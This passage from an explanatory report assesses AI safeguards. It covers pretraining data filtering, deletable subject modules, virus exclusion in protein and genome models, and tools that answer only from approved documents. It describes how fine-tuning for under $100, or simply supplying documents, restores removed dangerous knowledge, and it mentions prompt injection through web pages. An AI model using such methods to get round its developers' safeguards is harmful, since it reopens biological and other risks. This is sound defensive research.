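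In absolute terms, though, 305 million tokens is little, about 0.06% of what the models had read in training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put a price on it. They assume that a run of that length restores the lost performance and estimate that it takes close to ten hours on one of Nvidia's H200 chips. At $5 an hour this comes to about $50, and they conclude that reversal would cost less than $100. (Their own experiments concern models of proteins, which the next section takes up.)

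That price covers only the computing. Maiwald and colleagues assume that suitable text is already available, and note that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that getting the text would be the main obstacle. The research datasets and tests behind WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would presumably need scarcer experts. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that anyone able to run a short attack could run a long one for little more money. Filtering therefore looks like a reasonable barrier to a novice working alone but a poor one to a group that already has the papers and a competent programmer.

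The apparent height of the barrier also depends heavily on how researchers test it. In an experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a small model trained without biology articles needed 85 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that a larger model trained without medical documents needed only 0.1 million. They gave the attacker the fastest training settings they could find and counted the restriction as undone once the model predicted medical journal articles as well as an unfiltered model did. Numbers from different studies therefore can't be ranked against each other. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues, partly from tests on the *Deep Ignorance* models, that removing information does not by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it.

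Glarou and Jaggi try to make the missing knowledge harder to restore by also using the discarded documents. The model trains on filtered text, but after every fiftieth step it takes one step that makes it worse at predicting medical text. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 |
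| Filtering documents, then "unlearning" after training | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 |

With suppression, an attacker needed about 20 times as many training tokens to restore the model's medical knowledge, and the model's general ability hardly changed. The increase was only about threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work even better at larger sizes. But the attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model was also no worse at medical questions than one trained with token filtering.

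### When a document supplies the missing knowledge

People can get around filtering without retraining the model by giving it the missing information to read. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the models had to rely on memory. In the open-book version, they could read the abstract containing the answer, and both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand text about them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the same limitation and recommends filtering only as one layer of protection among several.

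Suppose the pharmacy assistant's developer has filtered everything about a certain poison out of the training data, and the hospital then lets the assistant search the web. If a user asks for a fact about the poison that appears in a public paper, the assistant can find the paper and read the answer there, so the filter only delays the answer by a few seconds. The filter still works for facts that appear nowhere online, because the assistant can't look them up.

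Many requests fall between these cases. A user might want the assistant to reconcile several papers that disagree, or to work out why a procedure failed. The open-book test provides little evidence about such requests, because each question came with the right passage and was meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had read it. An assistant with no background in the subject might search for the wrong terms or trust a bad source. Filtering probably protects better against requests for expert judgement than against requests for facts, though a capable model that can read a hundred papers in an afternoon may gain much of that judgement from them.

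O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find a dangerous page, so can the person using it, so the model adds little to the risk. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for an agent that finds, reads and combines many sources for someone who couldn't have understood them.

The developer's remaining options depend on who runs the search. A company that hosts the model can block certain pages or check the results before the model reads them. The user of an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool or paste in the text. Circuit breaking helps a little where filtering doesn't, because it impairs a model's use of text on the forbidden subject even when that text contains the answer. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

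The same weakness makes filtering less harmful to legitimate users. A nurse treating an overdose needs facts about toxic doses, and the hospital could supply them by adding a poisons handbook to the documents that the assistant searches. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could do this on a larger scale by giving only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses). The filtered model would then be the default, and companies would need to guard access to the database.

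### Storing a subject where it can be deleted

A database may not fully replace knowledge learned in training. A developer who wants a complete model for vetted researchers and a restricted one for everyone else could train two models, but large training runs are very expensive. Some researchers instead try to train one model that stores its knowledge of the sensitive subject in a separate set of parameters, which the developer can later delete.

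Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network for the subject. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, only the reserved part changes. They switch off the reserved part for some of the other text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero in one copy to get a restricted model, and leaves another copy unchanged as the full model.

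They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on the English Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the restricted model knew less biology than models trained on filtered articles. It needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. Undoing the restriction took 92 million tokens of biology text. That was as many as for a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles, and seven times as many as for a model that had "unlearned" biology after training.

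The method's main advantage is that it tolerates bad labels. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish. They had left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, which an ordinary filter would have let through. After the deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as ordinary training on about 1 million tokens would have taught it. Once the model had learned from the labelled stories to store Spanish in the reserved part, most of what it learned from the unlabelled ones went there too.

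In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several subjects at once. They add a small module to the network for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. One training run then replaces five runs on filtered data, one that leaves out all four subjects and four that each include one of them, and uses a fifth of the compute. The developer can also switch on any combination of modules, which gives 16 versions of the model.

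Roland and colleagues scored each model's knowledge of the excluded subject by how far through training an ordinary model would be equally good at it. With half the labels missing, the modular model scored 60% and the filtered model 85%, where lower is better. Even 60% may seem high for a subject the model is supposed to lack, but they suggest that small models predict virology papers mostly through general skill with English. The score fell as they scaled from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but they haven't tested whether it keeps falling in the largest models or whether later chatbot training would weaken the separation.

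Neither method makes missing knowledge harder to restore in an open-weight model than good filtering does. The developer has to delete the sensitive part before publishing, and the published model is then open to the same fine-tuning attacks. A company running the model on its own servers can restore the subject by switching a module back on. This is convenient for serving trusted users, but a thief who copied all the parameters would get the dangerous knowledge too.

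### Filtering in commercial models

Several large developers say they filter training data for safety. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third and preserved its useful capabilities. The academic studies found a much stronger effect, with scores near chance, but they used different tests and models.

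OpenAI reused filters built for GPT-4o on the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it also cut several biology datasets by about half. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss stayed below the company's threshold for high capability even after hostile fine-tuning. But the filtering may have contributed little to that result. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite work that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and they infer that its effectiveness depends heavily on how a developer implements it.

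Those details are hard to find. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' published descriptions often omit how much data they removed. Some filtering has little to do with weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters aimed at individual harms for future models.

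The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reasons filters make mistakes at this scale. Training data comes in many languages, ideas of what is offensive vary between cultures, and the same passage can be harmful in one context and useful in another. A developer may also discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

The report also concludes that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Removing insults from the training data, for example, doesn't reliably stop a model from being made to insult people. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect the difference arises because a dangerous laboratory technique depends on precise facts that appear in few documents,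 while rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a bad request, needs no special facts and can emerge from almost any text. A model may also need to have seen some abuse to recognise and refuse it.

A field broad enough to filter well usually contains much that people need, so removing it also makes the model less useful. Casper and colleagues report that filtering narrower scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards, and they leave open whether it can work where harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined. Their main example is cybersecurity. A model that had never read about how attackers break into computers would be poorly suited to defending a pharmacy's systems.

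## Is a model built for one field safer than a general one?

Training a model on a single field, instead of filtering one subject out, can prevent harm outside that field without making the model harmless within it. A pharmacy assistant that knew about medicines and little else probably couldn't write malicious software or plan a fraud, but it might still explain how to poison someone, because that is part of knowing about medicines.

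Even the protection outside the field depends on how the developer built the model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) observes that most models for a particular field are general models with further training. An assistant made that way keeps much of the general model's knowledge, even if its instructions limit it to discussing medicines. A truly narrow model would have fewer dangerous abilities and might be easier to inspect. It would also lack the wide range of skills a system needs to operate on its own in the world, an argument close to Drexler's case for bounded services.

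Biology is a good place to examine both kinds of safety, because some of its models have learned from nothing but biological data.

### Models of proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters. To train a protein model, developers typically hide some of the letters in many natural proteins and adjust the model until it guesses them well. A genome model learns from DNA, whose four letters are called nucleotides. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that one such model, Evo 2, learns by predicting the next nucleotide, much as a language model predicts the next word.

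These guesses are useful because evolution tends to eliminate changes that stop a gene or protein from working. A model trained on enough natural sequences usually gives such changes a low probability, so a researcher can estimate a mutation's effect by comparing the probabilities the model gives the sequence with and without it. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) reports that Evo 2, which was trained on more than 128,000 genomes, was over 90% accurate at telling harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

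The models can also write new sequences. Biohub's *ESM3* describes how researchers used the protein model of that name to design a fluorescent protein. They made 96 candidates and picked a dim one unlike any protein in nature. From it they generated another 96, some about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins. The best was only 58% similar to its nearest known relative. Genome models have also produced working viruses that infect bacteria. ScienceBlog reports that 16 designs worked, a success rate of 5.6%.

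None of these systems can hold a conversation, so they can't deceive or manipulate anyone. But a biology model's skills can be used to cause harm as well as to prevent it. BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to coronavirus proteins, and according to Biohub, the adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A model that can recognise which variants are more dangerous could in principle help someone create one.

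### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open leave out

Evo 2 is an open-weight genome model. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. They did this to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause human disease. They kept bacteria-infecting viruses, which have many uses in research and medicine.

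Brixi and colleagues then checked whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 predicted the excluded viruses' genomes poorly, and its probabilities did not correlate with measurements of how well mutated proteins from human viruses functioned. When testers tried to get it to generate proteins from such viruses, the results were effectively random. The researchers also warned that further training might undo the protection.

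ESM3-open is a version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion parameters; the largest version has 98 billion. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) quote its developers as saying they removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from the Select Agents and Toxins List, a US government list of dangerous pathogens and poisons. The developers also stopped the model from following prompts about viruses and toxins. The model's documentation, *esm3-sm-open-v1*, mentions a keyword filter on the part that describes what a protein does.

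Black and colleagues point out that weakening a model's knowledge of viruses may also hinder vaccine design, where speed matters most during an epidemic. Developers have therefore set different limits. The *Protein Set Transformer* developers judged their model's risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses it was trained on infect humans. The same paper notes that the web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, blocks requests for certain viral proteins, which restricts users without weakening the model.

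### Filtering protein models of different sizes

The checks on Evo 2 could show that it was bad at viruses, but not how good it would have been without the exclusion. To find out, researchers have to train the same model with and without the excluded data. Maiwald and colleagues did this with ESM-2, an older and widely used family of protein models. They gave models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the same amount of training.

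They defined nested levels of filtering. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. The next removed only the viral proteins. Narrower levels removed only proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the narrowest level used in training removed only those from viruses that infect humans. They also defined two smaller groups, but used them only to sort the test results.

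The team tested each model on viral and non-viral proteins. The model had to guess hidden amino acids, predict how mutations would affect a protein, and supply the information needed to work out which distant parts of a folded protein touch. On all three tests, the damage to performance on viral proteins tended to be greater in larger models.

The mutation test shows why. Its score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations in the same order as laboratory measurements do and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The table shows how much that score improves from the smallest model to the largest.

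| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on non-viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they got larger, presumably because viral proteins have much in common with other proteins. But they gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered models, so the gap widened. On non-viral proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models gained almost exactly the same amount. The other two tests also showed little or no loss outside viruses, and the largest filtered models were slightly better at predicting which parts of non-viral proteins touch.

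This result is cleaner than those of most language-model studies because the database records which organism each protein comes from, so no classifier is needed to infer what a text is about. The averages don't show how uneven the effect was across virus families. In the largest model, a single family accounted for more than three quarters of the drop in performance at predicting hidden amino acids. The unfiltered models had performed best on that family, so they had the most to lose there. On the mutation test, it was the only family for which the team could be confident that performance had dropped at all.

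Wider filters increased prediction error more, but with diminishing returns. In the models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many database entries as the narrowest, but the extra prediction error was only about 1.6 times as large. Widening the filter helped more in larger models.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The retraining slightly worsened the model's performance on other proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viral ones.

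The team had expected larger models to need less of the missing data, because they learn more from each example. The larger models did learn faster, but they also had more to catch up on, and the second effect was stronger. At the same hourly price, reversal would cost under $2 for a model with 150 million parameters and about $15 for one with 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising at the same rate, reversal would cost a few thousand dollars for a model with 60 billion parameters, which a small company or a determined group could still afford.

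They conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable. It weakens the targeted ability and almost nothing else, but a filtered model retains some knowledge of viruses. It isn't durable because anyone with the data, some skill and about $80 can reverse it. Finding the data is probably the main obstacle with language models, but it is easy here because most of the relevant protein sequences are already in public databases.

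When the team removed only some viruses from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those viruses and stayed about as good at the rest, so knowledge of one virus family did not readily make up for missing data on another. Limiting access to sensitive data might therefore protect better than filtering it out of a model's training data when anyone can still download it. Limiting access would help mainly with data that scientists have not yet published.

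The study has limits. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and ESM-2 is relatively weak on viruses to begin with. The tests also measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, not whether it would help anyone cause harm.

### Outside tests of Evo 2

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, independent researchers Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also examined Evo 2 and found that further training could restore some of the excluded ability, sometimes quickly. They found that the published model already contained some information relevant to the excluded viruses, although its ordinary predictions had not revealed it. The developers had checked those predictions and the sequences the model generated, so they could easily have missed this information.

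Wei and colleagues describe Evo 2's abilities in this area as modest and not readily exploitable, even after their interventions. They object only to relying on filtering as the sole defence.

Black and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the following month. After they gave Evo 2 further training on viruses, it scored 0.59 on a virus-related prediction task where guessing scores 0.5. An existing tool built for that task scored about 0.8. Limited computing power forced the team to shorten the sequences the retrained model could read, which may have lowered its score. Still, the narrowest system in the comparison was the most capable at the sensitive task, which suggests that specialisation alone does not make a model safe.

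They also warn that people can connect biological models to other systems, so that one tool's output becomes another's input. A genome model can't read a research paper or plan an experiment, but an agent that can do both could run the genome model as a tool. Testing each system separately could miss what they can do together.

### How much ability a specialised model gives up

In 2023 it seemed plausible that a language model built for one field would do its job better than a general one. Bloomberg, the financial data company, built BloombergGPT from news, company filings, press releases and its own archives. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that the model outperformed existing ones on financial tasks, by a wide margin at judging whether a text was positive or negative. On general tests it was the best model of its size but fell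 behind Google's PaLM, which was about ten times larger.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) calls BloombergGPT a "mixed-domain" model, and BloombergGPT's developers tested it on 42 general language tasks as well as 17 financial ones. Its success therefore supports adding specialist text to a broad model more than it supports leaving general text out.

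General models have since improved so much that few developers build a specialised language model from scratch. By May 2025, according to Michaud and colleagues, the most capable systems in any given field were general ones. The best models at mathematics and programming also knew about Roman history and home cooking. A hospital that wants the most capable assistant will therefore probably get one built on a general model, even if it is sold as a medical model, and so won't have the protection of a model that knows little outside its field.

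In biology, specialist data is still very important. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 models of DNA and RNA on virus tasks and found that the variety of organisms in the training data mattered more than the number of parameters. One task, scored from 0 to 100, was to place viruses in their biological groups, including viruses from genera absent from the final classifier's training examples.

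| Model | Training before the task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LucaVirus | Included a wide range of viruses | 76 |
| AIDO.DNA, 7 billion parameters | No viruses | 70 |
| BiLSTM, a simple network | None | 66 |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Only viruses that infect bacteria | 58 |

The simple network shows how much a model could learn from the labelled examples alone. Evo 2's low score partly reflects its developers' decision to exclude most of the viruses in the test, so it can't be attributed to Evo 2 being a general model. Evo 2 came much closer to LucaVirus on predicting which kind of host a virus infects, scoring 81 to LucaVirus's 85. Ye and colleagues suggest that AIDO.DNA did well because the genomes of other organisms contain remnants of ancient viruses. If so, a developer who deletes every file labelled as a virus still leaves some viral material in the data.

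"General" also means different things in different fields. Biohub argues that generalist models are overtaking specialists and cites biology as an example, but its own generalist model covers only proteins. A model can be broad enough to learn the patterns that all proteins share without learning anything about law or computer networks. Language has no such convenient boundary, because understanding a single page can require knowledge of almost anything.

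### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Part of the advantage of general models may come from the order in which they learn. A student who has never learned fractions will struggle to calculate a drug dilution, even with a lot of practice. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to test whether neural networks have the same difficulty.

The network reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to decide whether the number of 1s in certain positions is even or odd. There are four easy tasks, each involving a different set of four positions, and one hard task involving all 16. If each easy answer *p* is 0 for even and 1 for odd, the hard answer is

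p = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) mod 2

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. A network that has learned the easy tasks only has to combine four answers. One that sees nothing but the hard task has to discover the whole rule at once.

The networks learned the hard task much more efficiently when they also trained on other, easier tasks. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples. When they mixed in the easy tasks, 27 out of 40 learned it, usually within 200 million examples.

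The researchers call their task "fairly contrived", and it shows only that the effect can occur. They note that self-driving cars don't need to be trained on a large body of text to drive. The protein models are another counterexample, since they performed almost as well on other proteins when their training data included no viruses. The effect probably matters more for work like a pharmacist's, which requires arithmetic, reading and some understanding of what patients mean. A model trained only on drug monographs might give every recommended dose correctly and still misinterpret a question about a child who has vomited half a tablet.

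### Cutting a general model down

A developer could accept the need for broad training and make the model narrow afterwards. One method is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one on the chosen subject. Another is pruning, which deletes parts of the large model and then trains what remains to recover the desired skill.

Michaud and colleagues first compared these methods on recognising handwritten even digits. Pruning a network that could already recognise all ten digits produced small, accurate networks from less data than distillation or training from scratch. They then pruned a version of Meta's Llama with 1 billion parameters, keeping only its ability to predict code in the programming language Python. Deleting parts of the model hurt its performance at first, but a little more training on Python restored it. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model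 again performed better than the alternatives, though the researchers call this finding tentative.

Pruning helps a developer who already has a general model and wants a smaller one that costs less to run. Its value for safety is less certain. In the Llama experiment, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. The model apparently had no separate set of parts for Python that the researchers could keep while discarding the rest. They also didn't test whether the pruned model had lost its unrelated skills, so it may have become smaller without becoming more specialized.

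The risk was clearer in the artificial task, where the researchers trained networks on two unrelated groups of tasks and pruned them to preserve one group. Skills from the other group often partly survived, although this varied between networks. The researchers also tried further training with a penalty that pushed whole groups of parameters towards zero unless the wanted task needed them. This removed the unwanted skill in the network they examined, but it is not yet known whether it would do so in a large language model. Roland and colleagues' modular models avoid some of this difficulty by assigning sensitive subjects to separate parts before training begins.

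A developer who prunes also has to train the general model first and then keep it secure.

How well narrow models can work may depend on what a general model's intelligence consists of. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, developers should eventually be able to extract only the ones a pharmacist needs. If it comes from a single, unified way of solving problems, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be very hard to build.

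## Are answers more reliable when a system may use only approved documents?

A hospital that can't get a strong model with narrow knowledge can still build its pharmacy assistant on a general model and give it only approved documents to answer from. This seems to help with some kinds of question, but tests don't support the claim in some companies' advertising that such systems never invent answers.

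### From question to answer

The work begins before anyone asks a question. A program splits the approved documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a nurse types a question, the embedding model converts that too, and the program looks for the closest passages. A common measure of how close a question *q* is to a passage *d* is

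similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The program pastes the best matches into the language model's input, along with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite them.

Working systems add further steps. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the steps used in GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British government services. Its developers filter out pages that contain personal information and keep each passage together with its headings. After the search, a second ranking favours current and relevant types of document, because similarity of meaning doesn't show whether a document is either. The language model also sorts incoming messages, so that greetings and requests for advice are handled differently from factual questions. Separate checks block inappropriate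 questions before the system answers and inspect the answer afterwards.

### Where errors enter

Suppose a nurse asks the pharmacy assistant what dose of a blood thinner to give a patient with severe kidney disease. One guideline gives the standard dose, and a table in another gives reduced doses for patients whose kidneys work poorly.

The search might return only the first guideline, because it discusses the drug at length and the table mentions it once. The assistant would then give a dangerous answer with a genuine citation. If the search finds the table, the model might still read the row for moderate disease instead of severe. If the patient is a child and the approved documents cover only adults, the assistant should say that it has no answer, but it might supply a dose from its training data.

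Even when a model is given the right passage, it may follow its training instead. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that this can happen because the model may have seen far more text about a general rule than about an exception. The search can also find the wrong document. When they asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, it named a real case by a different judge, probably because the document used the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

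### The legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested three commercial legal research tools. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance written by its publisher's lawyers, about 90,000 items. For comparison, the team tested GPT-4, which answered without searching any documents.

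The researchers put 202 questions to each system and registered the questions publicly beforehand, so that they couldn't pick only the ones that caused trouble afterward. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned rules that differ between courts or have changed over time, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as false if it made an untrue claim or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted it as incomplete if the system declined to respond or gave a correct answer without sources.

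| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | False (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools gave false answers less often than GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI, which had the smallest collection, did so mainly by answering less often. Nearly half of its complete answers were false. Its direct answers and those from Westlaw's tool were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

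Many of the errors came with real citations. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was defensible only in that the links led to real documents. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a California rule as still valid and cited the decision that had overturned it. An answer from Westlaw's tool had Nebraska's supreme court reversing the US Supreme Court on a federal question, which is impossible. Several of the tool's other answers gave the opposite of what a court had decided. To catch errors like these, a lawyer has to read the cited case, since looking it up only confirms that it exists.

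These error rates are out of date. The team ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards. A model working from memory is also no longer the obvious alternative, because general assistants can search the web. Buyers now have to choose between an approved collection and a strong general model that can search the whole web, and the more recent medical studies come closer to comparing the two.

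### Medical tools against general models

OpenEvidence, the best-known medical tool of this kind, answers doctors' questions from medical literature. Its sources include the *Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to an article titled *OpenEvidence*. Small tests comparing it with general chatbots have had mixed results. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support* found ChatGPT-4o 2.5 times as likely to give a fully accurate answer about heart-valve treatments, though the margin of error ran from almost no difference to sixfold. In *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, OpenEvidence gave complete answers to 14 of 15 clinicians' questions about a hormonal disorder. Gemini and two old versions of ChatGPT each gave between 7 and 10, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

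Two larger studies appeared in June 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the first, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the general models did better on all three tests. Two of the tests used 500 questions from public benchmarks, with other AI models as judges. Peer reviewers objected that general models had trained on the answers to those questions. The researchers then added the third test, which used 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Three doctors scored each answer without knowing which system had written it.

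OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It said the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked to use its software in their own medical AI and the company had refused. Oermann stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests.

The second study favoured OpenEvidence. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence and collected answers from it and from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all three with web search switched on. In the survey, 149 doctors compared pairs of unlabelled answers in their own specialties. The main score was

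win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

OpenEvidence scored 25% on accuracy, while Claude and Gemini each scored about −2% and GPT-5.5 scored −21%. OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, where it scored 39%.

None of the researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and the statistician who analysed the results did not know which system was which. But the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. On questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell to 14%.

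The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU team took its real questions from an institution's ChatGPT service, so each study favoured the kind of tool whose users had supplied the questions. Doctors may well use the two kinds of tool differently. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up things like drug doses but asks a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

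Rodman also worked on *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated how much harm would follow from taking or omitting each action on a long list. The researchers tested 20 general and specialist language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Depending on the system, the advice could lead to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, and their advice also changed less when the researchers added irrelevant details to a case.

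This is better evidence that clinical tools reduce severe errors than a preference survey is, but it doesn't show that the choice of documents causes the reduction. The companies also write careful instructions for their models, and Wu and colleagues suspect that these instructions are why asking for more complete advice improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse. To isolate the effect of the documents, researchers would have to test the same model with the same instructions twice, once with the approved collection and once with the open web.

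### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is a stricter example, because it may use only the guidance on the government's website, which has about 80,000 pages. It doesn't give advice, and when the site covers only part of a question, it gives a partial answer and directs the user to the nearest guidance.

The developers first tried GOV.UK Chat on invited users in late 2023. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), but the answers were not accurate enough for an official site. In the first of two public pilots that followed, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the website. Some got no answer to a question that the guidance covered because of how they had worded it, so the developers had the system ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. In the second pilot,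 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK phone app.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the system now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only answered questions, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). Many of the rest get a partly correct answer, since the assessors marked an answer inaccurate if it missed part of the question.

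Users' opinions hardly changed over the same period. In the latest survey, 73% found the system useful and 64% were satisfied, although the app study collected only 45 survey responses. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster answers. All these figures come from the service itself, which also says that the system scores higher than popular AI assistants on questions about government but gives no numbers for those assistants.

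The Government Digital Service opened GOV.UK Chat to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. Its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had used the chatbot by the official launch. The app's official page still listed it in August, and the service planned to start testing it across the website later in the year. The United States now has a counterpart, America.gov, which draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026).

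### Accuracy and severe harm

Citations mainly improve accuracy, and only when somebody opens them. Drawing answers from an official collection may even discourage people from checking. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes users who believed the answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK.

A closed corpus also makes some errors easier to correct. If the hospital replaces an outdated guideline, the assistant can use the new one for the next question without retraining. But someone has to notice that the guideline is outdated, and until then the assistant will cite it as confidently as any other. The result is usually just a wrong answer, but an outdated dose could kill a patient. Old material can't always be deleted, since lawyers sometimes need to read overturned decisions.

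Restricting a system to approved documents reduces its exposure to hostile text, which is the benefit that bears most directly on severe harm. An outsider can't use a web page to plant instructions for a system that never reads the web. GOV.UK Chat's safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick it during the pilots, but those attempts came from users, so they are weak evidence of how well it resists hostile documents. Accepting uploads from users, as America.gov does with PDF files, weakens the protection that a closed corpus provides. A closed corpus also prevents a model from using web search to recover knowledge that its developer filtered out of the training data.

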